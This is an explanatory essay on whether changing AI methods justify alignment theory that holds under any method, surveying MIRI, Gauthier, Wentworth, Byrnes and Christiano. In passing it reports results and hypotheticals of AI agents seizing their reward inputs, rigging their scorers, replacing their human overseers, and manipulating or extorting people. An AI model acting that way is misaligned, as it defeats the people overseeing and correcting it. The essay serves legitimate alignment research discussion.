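# Changing AI Methods as a Reason for Method-Independent Alignment Theory

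## What the argument says and the history it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Most people who work on it today study neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights, because companies use them to build the strongest AI systems. Since the 1950s, researchers have also built AI out of logical rules, probability tables and geometric techniques for sorting data, and neural networks have gone in and out of fashion more than once.

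Some alignment researchers concluded from this history that if the way people build AI keeps changing, safety work that fits today's systems may be useless by the time anyone badly needs it. They argue that researchers would do better to develop theory that holds however advanced AI ends up working. Others in the field think this is unlikely to be a good use of research effort.

### The argument

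No single author states the argument in exactly this form, but every step has had defenders.

1. The leading method in AI has changed repeatedly.
2. It will probably change again before people build the AI systems that matter most, those at or above human level.
3. Safety work made for one method loses most of its value when the method changes.
4. Researchers can develop useful theory now that holds for any method.

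Therefore such theory deserves priority over safety work made for the current method.

A method here is the general way people build AI systems at a given time. Many writers call this a "paradigm", a word that also suggests Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and the much stronger idea that rival scientific paradigms share no common measure. Gauthier (2018), in *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, disclaims Kuhn's meaning and uses the word only for the tools and procedures engineers use to reach their targets, which is all the argument requires.

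The leading AI method has changed before, though people count the changes differently, and the claim that it will change again in time is a forecast. One way to make such a forecast is to start from a base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases) and turn it into a rate of change, the estimated yearly chance that something replaces the leading method. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos reasoned roughly like this, without the numbers, when he predicted that the 2020s would be no different from earlier decades, each of which had its own dominant technique (reported in Hao, 2019, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*). Gauthier instead listed nine features of 2018 machine learning that might not last, including training a system first and deploying it afterwards, learning by a series of small adjustments, and the notion of a discrete "task".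 Gauthier expected most of the nine to be obsolete within decades, but admitted that this was an intuition.

Gauthier uses an analogy with horses to support the claim that safety work becomes useless when the method it was designed for is replaced. In the 1890s, manure from New York's more than a hundred thousand horses was a serious threat to public health. People swept it up, carted it off and set aside blocks of the city to hold it. When cars replaced horses, the problem disappeared and these solutions were no longer needed. Other problems remained but needed new solutions. Cars run people over, as runaway horses did, but airbags and stop lights look nothing like the measures that protected people from horses. A change of method can therefore make safety work useless in two ways, by removing the problem or by leaving the problem in place and making the old solution ineffective. The share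 of a piece of work's value that remains after the change is its carry-over. We can't estimate the carry-over in AI from one analogy, even a good one.

The hope for lasting theory also rests partly on analogy. Wentworth (2022), in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, gives the example of Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum. Noether proved it for classical physics, and the principle still holds in quantum mechanics, though her proof does not. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already made a bolder claim for its own research, saying that it was looking for insights that would be useful whatever design the first intelligent machines turned out to have. From here on, "method-independent theory" means theory with that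 aim.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a piece of safety work for the current method would be worth V if the method lasted. Let p be the chance that the method changes before the work is needed, and c the carry-over. The expected worth of the work is then

V × (1 − p + p × c).

As an illustration, if p is 0.8 and c is 0.1, the work keeps 28 percent of its value. If the carry-over is 0.7 instead, it keeps 76 percent. If the carry-over stays at 0.1 but the chance of a change is only 0.2, it keeps 82 percent. Work on current methods therefore loses much of its value only if a change is likely and the carry-over is low. Even at 28 percent, someone has to show that the theory is worth more. Premise 4 leaves that open, since theory can be useful without being very useful, and researchers may not finish it in time.

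### A short history of methods

Symbolic AI came first. The programmer writes down facts and rules in a formal language, and the program searches through what follows from them. An early example is the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved theorems of formal logic. Zhang (2023), in *A Historical Interaction Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, dates it to 1957 and credits it with pioneering heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search away from dead ends. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon proposed that systems that manipulate symbols, and only those systems, have everything general intelligence requires.

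Symbolic programs struggled with common sense. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) asked why robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but not help with housework. He answered that factories are constrained, while everyday life has too many exceptions to capture in precise definitions. Symbolic programs were also bad at recognizing patterns, which requires combining many weak clues.

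Neural networks are nearly as old. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, also from 1957, multiplied each input by a weight learned in training, added up the results and fired if the sum passed a threshold. Rosenblatt's team built a machine, the Mark I Perceptron, that used this scheme to classify images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of such units cannot compute some very simple functions, including "one or the other but not both". Zhang blames their book for the end of the first boom. Twenty years later, Minsky said that symbolic programs had improved so fast in the 1960s that they outclassed the networks, which also needed more computing power than anyone had. Minsky was not a neutral witness, but the two explanations are compatible.

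Expert systems were symbolic AI with narrower aims. Their builders gave up on general reasoning and wrote down what specialists in one field know, usually as if-then rules. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, worked out the structure of chemicals from mass spectrometer readings. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components a customer's computer order required. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The system still performed well enough, but it was getting harder to modify. Hao likewise attributes the decline of the whole approach to the number of rules that useful systems needed and the cost of writing them. Japan's abandonment of its "fifth generation" computer programme further hurt the reputation of expert systems, and according to Zhang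 people began to avoid the term.

Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with patterns learned from data. Several kinds competed through the 1990s and 2000s. One was the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows showing which variables influence which and a table of probabilities for each. Given some symptoms, the program calculates how likely each disease is. Pathfinder, developed at Stanford to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, worked this way by about 1990. Such systems handled uncertainty far better than if-then rules did. But somebody usually had to choose the variables, which is impractical for photographs, and exact calculation becomes infeasible when a network is large and densely connected.

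Kernel methods start from a formula, the kernel, that measures how similar two examples are. The best known is the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. A suitable kernel lets that boundary curve. In the mid-1990s, researchers at Bell Labs used support vector machines to read handwritten digits. Unlike neural networks, these machines had clean mathematics and a single best answer in training. However, the results depended heavily on the features people chose to describe each example, and training took much more computation as the number of examples grew.

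Meanwhile, neural networks had overcome the perceptron's limits in theory. Backpropagation, an algorithm that traces an error at the output back through the network and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error, made it possible to train several layers. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and Geoffrey Hinton and others improved it in the 1980s, but the hardware was too weak for it to be of much use. Deep learning is the same idea with many layers, more data and much faster computers. Its public breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton's group at the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, in the yearly ImageNet contest for image recognition. According to Hao, it won by more than ten percentage points. AlexNet had learned its features from the pixels, without anyone specifying them.

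AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across every part of an image. For language, researchers mostly used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time while updating a stored summary of what came before. This made them slow to train, and they tended to lose information about distant words. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once and so makes much better use of parallel hardware. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and the model behind the first ChatGPT are both transformers.

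### Three levels of change

How many times the leading method changed depends on what counts as a method, and three levels are easy to confuse. The broadest is the family, such as hand-written rules, Bayesian networks, kernel methods or neural networks. Within the family of neural networks, an architecture is the design of the network, such as convolutional, recurrent or transformer. A training recipe is the series of steps for training a given architecture. GPT-3's recipe was pretraining, which means learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added a stage of learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behaviour.

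| Change | New family? | New architecture? | New training recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines to AlexNet (2012) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent networks to transformers (from 2017) | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 (2020) to ChatGPT (2022) | No | No | Yes |

The move to transformers was thus a paradigm change if "paradigm" means architecture, but not if it means family. Writers do not always say which they mean. In 2022 Wentworth estimated that the next paradigm was less than five years away. The recent paradigms he cited were image classifiers, then image generators that train two networks against each other, then transformers, all of which are neural networks. Hao's decades run from early neural networks through symbolic approaches, knowledge-based systems (expert systems and their relatives), Bayesian networks and support vector machines to neural networks again. Those are mostly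 families, but the list separates the symbolic programs of the 1970s from the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, although people wrote the rules by hand in both. The paper abstracts Hao analysed begin in 1993, so the list is a journalist's summary for the early decades. Hao's article also counts the growing interest in reinforcement learning (learning by reward and punishment) as a further shift, and this shift is the closest to a change of recipe.

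The argument can go wrong by switching between these levels. Architectures and recipes change often, but the loss of safety work is easiest to believe when a whole family of methods falls out of use. For example, a technique for checking 6,200 if-then rules is not much help with a neural network. Combining the frequency of change at one level with the damage at another makes the case for method-independent theory look stronger than it is.

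### MIRI and the division among researchers

MIRI has done more than any other organization to put the argument into practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) recounts that Yudkowsky came to see that greater intelligence does not guarantee better morals, and that the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it focused mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning and decision-making, which is still the main programme of method-independent theory. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out the agenda. It covers questions that arise whether a machine uses explicit rules or learned weights, including decision theory, how an agent should model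 the world it belongs to, and "logical uncertainty", or how to reason about mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put most of its effort into more engineering-heavy alignment research. It judged that this work had largely failed, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. In 2024 it parted ways with its agent foundations team, a decision discussed at length in response to its June 2024 newsletter. MIRI said it made the wider change because alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Someone could accept that judgment about time and still think the theory would hold for any method. However, according to the strategy update, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some staff think it more plausible that humanity could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms, which bears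 directly on the argument.

The question divided alignment researchers because there were so few of them. MIRI's research team had three people in 2015, and a researcher who spent those years on decision theory could not also spend them on neural networks. The two sides also disagreed about whether safety research would transfer from one AI method to the next. Several early readers of Gauthier's essay objected that it might well transfer. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical parts of the field but remained unconvinced about the rest. Much of the disagreement depended on how seriously people took the possibility of what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called "prosaic AGI", human-level AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works.

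Three positions came out of this. The first is that researchers should prioritize method-independent theory because it will be useful whatever people end up building. The second is that they should work on current methods, which may lead to human-level AI and will in any case teach lasting lessons. The third is that they should work on current systems and leave later methods to the researchers of that time, who will know what those methods are.

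## The case for theory that does not depend on the method

The fullest defence of theory-first research is still Nate Soares's 2015 essay explaining MIRI's approach. Soares assumes only that smarter-than-human AI will be newly written software and not, say, a working copy of a human brain. He doesn't try to guess how people will build it, and he makes no strong claims about when it will arrive. That leaves a researcher with very little to go on, so Soares proposes a way to find problems worth working on regardless.

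### Problems that remain when everything is easier

Soares asked what we would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if computing power were unlimited and the AI's goal were very simple. Among the problems that would remain, MIRI looked for those that passed three filters: researchers could do productive mathematics on them now, ordinary AI research was unlikely to deal with them along the way, and nobody could safely hand them to an AI, since an unreliable reasoner is a poor choice to design reliable ones. Soares expected little argument about the filters. The controversial claim was that asking this question leads to results that will make AI safer whatever its architecture. Soares used "architecture" to mean the whole design of a system, not just the layout of a neural network.

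Making a problem easier by assuming unlimited computing power can produce results that outlast a method, because AI methods differ largely in how they handle limited computing power. Soares separated problems that a big enough computer could solve by brute force from problems that nobody would know how to solve even with such a computer. On this view, deep learning is a powerful way of doing in practice what brute force could already do in principle, and whatever replaces it will presumably be another. A problem that brute force can't solve would therefore remain under either method.

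Image recognition is a problem that brute force can solve. Imagine an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. With enough computing power, a program can treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about what is going on inside the box. It throws out the hypotheses that disagree with what the box has done so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. In the standard scheme, each extra bit of length halves the weight. If L(h) is the length of hypothesis h in bits, and s(h, a) is the score that h predicts for answer a, the program picks the answer with the highest value of

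Σ 2^(−L(h)) × s(h, a),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses that remain. This is a cut-down version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. It is wildly impractical, but it shows that people know what a solution would be.

The box has to be indestructible because the program uses only the scores its hypotheses predict. It would break the box open and rig the scorer if that led to a higher score than answering the questions.

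Now take away the score. Soares's example is a program on a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and for the sake of the exercise nobody minds what the program takes apart to get the carbon. Roughly, it has to do three things:

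1. Build a model of the world from what its sensors report.
2. Use the model to predict what would happen under each plan it could carry out.
3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out a plan that leads to a good one.

Brute force fails at the first step. It can find hypotheses that predict the sensor readings very well, but each is just a program that outputs the right bits. No part of the program is labelled "carbon atom", so the machine cannot count the diamond in a predicted future. Labelling the atoms once by hand would not be enough, because the machine might start with models that describe matter as atoms and later find that a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons predicts better. The old label would then refer to nothing in the new model. People cope with such changes easily, and a jeweller who learns some physics still cares about diamonds.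 But in 2015 nobody could write down how people do this, and MIRI regarded the other two steps as unsolved too.

A supervisor could bring the score back by pressing a button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamonds, and the machine could maximize button presses. That is much easier to program, but it gives the machine a goal about a button rather than diamonds. Soares doubted that a supervisor could always get correct behaviour this way from a much more intelligent system.

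The diamond problem is appealing because it can be stated without reference to rules, kernels or neurons. Readers of the essay objected to its use of unlimited computing power. One argued that the puzzle about changing models comes from AIXI, which has enough computing power to look for a single true model of the world and derive everything else from it. A real machine would have to keep many models, at different levels of detail, and switch between them. It would still need "carbon atom" to mean the same thing in all of them, but anyone building a generally intelligent machine would have to solve that anyway, probably by experiment. If so, the problem fails MIRI's own test, which is that ordinary AI research will not solve it. This objection is serious because the reader accepts that the problem is real and disputes only that theorists need to solve it first.

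Another reader, Jacob Cannell, compared modern AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations, test them by experiment and rarely prove anything. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems could have said the same in the 1970s. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others then developed the theory of probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, and it replaced a whole class of improvised rules. Cannell answered that this had happened quickly only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-made systems remained in use nearly everywhere else until neural networks began to replace them. He overstates this, since the leading speech recognition systems had used hidden Markov models, a kind of graphical model, for decades. But the neural networks that eventually took over computer vision and other fields did not come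 out of Pearl's theory, which is a problem for anyone who uses his work as the model of how theory prepares the way for practice.

### Theory that came before the machines

Soares granted that people are bad at predicting technology decades ahead. But MIRI argued that people have done much better at working out the theory of a technical problem that far ahead, when they put in enough effort. If that is right, uncertainty about future methods is not a reason to wait, because a theorist does not need to know which method will prevail.

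Soares's most detailed example is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a machine that toured as an automatic chess player, was a hoax with a person inside. But part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a computer could play perfectly by working through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, still relied on the idea of searching such a tree. Someone with Poe's understanding of the problem would not have known where to start building a chess-playing machine.

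MIRI's other precedents are the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. Philosophers and mathematicians had been running into paradoxes about chance for centuries before Kolmogorov and others made the subject rigorous. Hardly anyone builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but engineers can use the theory to predict when a practical one will fail. For example, no system that handles uncertainty by probability can learn that something is true if it starts out giving it a probability of zero.

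People still cite these precedents. In the discussion under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), one reader pointed out that people invented programming languages able to express any computation before they built machines able to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they built quantum computers.

These events all happened, but the examples are included because they succeeded. Measuring how often advance theory proves useful would also require counting the theories that nobody ever used, and Soares offered no such count. The cases are also easier than alignment in some respects. Chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning. Turing could model his machine on a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper. Gamblers and insurers had been calculating odds for centuries before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, so his theory formalized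 existing practice as much as it anticipated later practice.

A year before Soares's essay, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard described in detail what this kind of research might look like. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) points out that the two usual ways to make AI safe, testing and formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification), work only on "particular extant systems". Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted a third approach for machines that do not exist yet. They took its name from Eric Drexler, who used "exploratory engineering" for the study of what physical law permits, regardless of what current tools can make. For example, Richard Feynman reasoned in 1959 that physics allowed someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in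 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller surface.

Theorists pick out a class of AI agents by some mathematical property, such as maximizing a reward that comes from the environment, and then prove how those agents would behave. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of advanced agent would seize control of their own inputs, like the laboratory rats of the 1950s that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depended on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with something more reliable. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid seizing control of its inputs if it had some prior knowledge of its environment and pursued a goal defined over its own model of the world instead of a reward.

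Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that AIXI-like models might never lead to useful designs. They hoped for early warning of problems, like that from Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on how a program might leak the data it handles, which gave computer security researchers a problem to work on. Their theorems hold for a reward-maximizer whether it is built with rules or neural networks, but not for a system that maximizes no reward. Reinforcement learning was one of the nine features of 2018 machine learning that Gauthier thought might not last. So a result can be independent of the family of methods and the architecture but still depend on an assumption about training.

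### Why solutions go out of date

Even if all these precedents are sound, work on current methods might also be a good investment. Gauthier argues against it using the example of horses, cars and airbags. Gauthier wrote the essay after a workshop on AI safety, where many researchers assumed that solving the safety problems of the next generation of systems would also help with superintelligent ones. The essay challenges that assumption. Some of the researchers, for example, had built tiny grid worlds to test whether learning agents behaved safely, and said they had designed the tests with very powerful agents in mind.

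The usual reason for starting early was that solutions might take decades. Gauthier's worry about a "paradigmatic gap" counts against starting early, because the earlier someone starts on a problem, the more likely it is that the AI method will change before anyone needs the answer.

Gauthier suggested testing whether a safety problem would still matter, and its solution would still work, whether or not each assumption that might fail holds. The problem of specifying rewards for advanced AI does badly on this test. By Gauthier's count, it depends on at least four of the nine features: reinforcement learning, data whose statistics stay the same over time, a fixed set of separate actions, and actions whose effects the designer has specified in advance. If each feature had an independent 80 percent chance of lasting until the work was needed, all four would last with probability 0.8⁴, or about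 41 percent. The chances are surely not independent, and a solution might still work without one of the features, but modest doubts about each assumption can add up to serious doubt about the work.

Gauthier's criticism was aimed at research that falls between work on current problems and the most philosophical work. Research on problems that deployed systems already have, such as attackers corrupting the training data, is useful immediately and needs no defence. Gauthier also made an exception for the most philosophical research, but did not recommend MIRI's programme. Gauthier left open how to do research that would last, though the essay mentioned spreading the work across several possible future methods as one option. Some early readers suggested that safety research might itself bring about the next method, for instance by forcing people to build systems that withstand deliberate attack.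 Gauthier thought this possible, but saw no reason to call such work safety research instead of better machine learning.

The comparison with horses also helps theorists less than it seems to. Gauthier stressed that engineers in the 1890s could not have foreseen the dangers of cars, let alone prevented them, and theorists now may be no better at foreseeing the dangers of later AI. A defender of MIRI's approach could reply that some facts about transport apply to any vehicle. The energy in a collision grows with the mass and with the square of the speed, for a horse-drawn bus and a car alike. Somebody who knew that in 1890 could have predicted that faster vehicles would kill more people, though they could not have designed an airbag.

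### Wentworth and Dovetail

In 2025 Wentworth made a stronger claim than Gauthier's. Wentworth considers it obvious that methods will change before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and thinks alignment research has to produce results that hold across the change. A common reply is that people can use today's techniques to align the first AI systems able to do research, and those systems can do the rest. Wentworth answers that somebody still has to judge what the systems produce, because research may look fine to the person who asked for it and then fail under the next method, and people who do not understand what generalizes will not notice.

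A researcher on the other side of that exchange thought people could find other evidence for trusting an AI system by checking its judgement on questions whose answers they could assess. The researcher also suggested that developers could keep using deep learning, even if another method would be more competitive, so that existing safety tools still applied. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen. The suggestion deserves more attention than it usually gets. People who make the argument from changing methods tend to treat a change as something that happens to safety researchers, but AI companies choose which methods to use.

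In research, Wentworth looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different alignment plans at once. *The Plan*, Wentworth's update from the end of 2025, gives most weight to "natural abstraction", the idea that some ways of summarizing the world are useful to any observer. Its example is a gas in a box, where every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after nineteen collisions. Soon the observer can make predictions about the gas only from its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which collisions don't change. This limit comes from the gas itself, so it applies equally to a person, an alien or a superintelligence, however its mind works.

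If many concepts are like this, researchers could hope to find them inside any sufficiently capable AI, and theory about them would still apply if AI methods changed. To check, Wentworth also proposes training neural networks of several architectures on the same kinds of data and looking for what they represent in common. But the temperature of a gas is an easy case, and it is doubtful that the same holds for the harder concepts alignment needs, which concern what people care about. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a very different mind might not have them.

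Dovetail, the small agent foundations group that Altair leads, makes a related bet. In *Our research agenda*, the group says it expects a system's safety to depend largely on general properties, such as how strongly it optimizes, whether it does so only within a limited domain, and how closely it resembles an ideal agent. It also bets that mathematics is a more efficient way to understand these properties than experiments on existing models, and that people will be able to apply the results to the AI they build. Dovetail calls these properties "architectural", but they are unrelated to the difference between a recurrent network and a transformer.

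In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail admits that it is very hard to see how papers in category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, would change what programmers at OpenAI type. It thinks a more realistic hope is for results that steer people towards or away from whole kinds of system, and it does not expect formulas that engineers can plug numbers into. Chaos theory, for example, gives forecasters a good reason not to predict the weather a month ahead. Similarly, programmers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of its input size when they can find one that grows with the square, and they do not need to work out either time in seconds.

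That example also shows a drawback of generality. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways to sort a list, both take time that typically grows in proportion to n log n for a list of n items. But quicksort is often faster because it makes better use of a processor's fast memory, and a theory that leaves out the machine cannot explain this difference.

### Preparing for one particular successor

Steven Byrnes also expects the method to change, but prepares for a single successor. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors, will never reach superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to it. His evidence for a better algorithm is the human brain. Its cortex is, more or less, one learning algorithm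 repeated across a hundred million similar units. The design fits in a small genome, and it was enough, without any redesign, for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar.

The successor would still be machine learning. Byrnes classes it as a reinforcement learning agent and thinks that, for alignment, it has somewhat more in common with the systems that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with LLMs. If he is right, safety work on those older agents could become useful again, a possibility the horse analogy leaves out.

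Byrnes argues for starting safety work now because he expects the move to superintelligence to be fast. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. The new method might also need so little computing power that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI of human ability. Later researchers would have almost no time to study the method before it became dangerous, so the safety work has to be done while the method is still obscure. These estimates are guesses, as Byrnes says of several of them, and the urgency depends on them.

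The 2025 edition of Byrnes's yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, gives a "diplomatic" and an "undiplomatic" reason for not working on LLMs. The diplomatic one is that nobody knows what form human-level AI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different possibilities, and very few are preparing for the one Byrnes studies. The undiplomatic one is that LLMs will probably plateau first. In June 2026 Byrnes took back the word "plateau", because LLMs might keep improving while always lacking something important, just as chess engines get better every year without coming any closer to taking over the world. The forecast has not changed, and the December 2026 edition repeats the same account of the danger with minor updates.

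Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it, because a simple and valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time. For example, researchers in statistics were confused about cause and effect for decades before Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework. *Foom & Doom 1* also predicted that LLMs would help to find the next method only in the way that search engines and software libraries do. This prediction may be wrong, because AI models have begun to do original mathematics. The founders of the research nonprofit Sequent cite the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

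The undated *My research agenda and work* similarly bets on a nearer successor, LLMs with extra human-like mental abilities. It aims to predict the first transformative AI in enough detail to see how its alignment would fail. Both programmes give researchers something concrete to study. Byrnes, for example, can ask what reward function a brain-like system should have and look at real brains for clues. But the work is useful mainly if the guess about the successor is right, and Soares wanted to avoid relying on long-range guesses about technology.

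### Other reasons to want theory

Many people who favour theory would favour it even if neural networks were never replaced. Soares's first argument for MIRI's approach was about opacity. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. Tests in a simulation would have missed this unless its designers had thought to include radio waves. Soares concluded that testing will never be enough for a search process smarter than its designers, and that somebody has to understand why it finds the solutions it does.

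As people keep using neural networks they do not understand, this argument gets stronger and the one from changing methods gets weaker. Someone who accepts both can give up the argument from changing methods and still have a good reason to do theory, though perhaps a different kind of theory.

Sequent, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026, is a good example. It wants to raise at least $100 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, which would make it far larger than MIRI's research team ever was while MIRI led this field. Its founders argue that the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before training a superintelligence, that it will turn out well. They do not base this argument on changing methods. Among other things, they hope to prove that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour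 acceptably rare, given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Sequent plans to prove its results under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

Sequent lists agent foundations among its interests, but much of its founders' work is on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. That work would lose a good part of its value if people stopped building AI out of neural networks.

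## The case for working on the methods at hand

Paul Christiano argued in 2016, a year after Soares explained MIRI's approach, that alignment researchers should accept the risk of tying their work to one method. In an essay on prosaic AI alignment, he proposed that human-level AI built by known methods should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10 percent, though he did not claim it was likely, and he thought that nobody knew how to align it.

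Christiano expected prosaic AGI to learn by reinforcement, because other known approaches would need new ideas to exceed human ability. He imagined such a system running an organization with profit as its reward. It might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also influence governments and manipulate or extort people. The shareholders could keep the proceeds as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal, and the law could restrain the system while it was weak. Both safeguards would fail as AI improved. Developers could agree to use only restricted versions, but anyone who used fewer restrictions would gain an advantage.

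This resembles Soares's worry about the machine that maximizes button presses instead of diamonds. Christiano argued that the danger was already concrete. In 2016 a programmer could write a learning program that might exceed human ability with enough computing power and tuning, but nobody could write even a speculative program for aligning it. He did not expect progress in AI to close this gap, because the builders of prosaic AGI would, by definition, learn nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Studying the finished system might make alignment research several times more efficient, but it would not give researchers an idea they lacked.

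### A 10 percent chance

Christiano took prosaic AGI seriously because he knew of no convincing argument against it and because, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required people to understand how to think. He guessed that someone in 1990, forced to describe a concrete way to build human-level AI, could easily have put 10 to 20 percent on the same cluster of methods. If asked what *prosaic* AGI in particular would look like, that person could have given the cluster 20 to 40 percent.

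Christiano offered the 1990 estimate in reply to people who think nobody can anticipate methods decades ahead. But he made it after deep learning had succeeded, when it was easy to see which ideas from 1990 deserved attention. And his imaginary forecaster would still have given other methods a probability of 80 to 90 percent.

A theorist could accept Christiano's figure of a 10 percent chance that known methods are enough and still keep working on theory. On that figure, there is a 90 percent chance that the method changes first. If a tenth of the value of work on the current method carries over to the new one, that work has 19 percent of the expected value it would have if the method were sure to last. If half carries over, it has 55 percent. So at the bottom of Christiano's range, the case for prosaic work depends heavily on his other arguments.

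One argument for working on current methods is about timing. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research matters perhaps ten times more if powerful AI arrives within fifteen years than if it arrives later. Later arrival leaves time for many more people to work on the problem, and with diminishing returns, each hour then counts for less. If powerful AI arrives early, people are also more likely to be using methods they already have.

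Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 25 percent chance that powerful AI arrives within fifteen years. Suppose also that people build it with present methods half the time if it arrives by then, but only 5 percent of the time if it comes later. The overall chance that present methods are used is then about 16 percent. If the early cases count ten times as heavily because an hour of work is worth more in them, as Christiano suggests, present methods account for about 40 percent of the weighted total.

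The factor of ten was a rough guess, and there are two good replies to the argument. First, giving early arrival extra weight makes sense only if research done by then can still help, so someone who thinks that aligning neural networks would take many decades should care more about the cases with more time. Second, early arrival need not come through present methods, since a new method could take over quickly, as Byrnes expects.

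### Working without the details

Christiano thought alignment research on prosaic AGI was nearly as feasible in 2016 as it would be once such a system existed. The proposals of the time depended only weakly on details researchers would learn while building one, such as the architecture or how the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Finding any plausible approach that worked regardless of those details would be a big accomplishment.

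Christiano therefore also wanted a kind of method-independence. He hoped for an approach that would still work after changes of architecture, and many changes of recipe, as long as people kept building AI that learns. Soares wanted results that would also hold if people switched to a different family of methods.

Gauthier's checklist shows that research on specifying rewards depends on assumptions such as reinforcement learning, not on the layout of a neural network. Even if Christiano is right that architecture hardly matters, a different training method could make this research inapplicable. He also allowed that the details might eventually become critical.

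Suppose they are critical already, so that work aimed at one design is worthless for every other. Christiano argued that knowing the right design in advance would still speed up the work by a factor of at most

1 / (probability of the likeliest design).

Suppose one of three designs will win, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A researcher who doesn't know which should spend the next hour on the first, and that hour has a 50 percent chance of being useful. Knowing the winner in advance would make the hour certain to be useful, which doubles its expected value, so the bound is 2.

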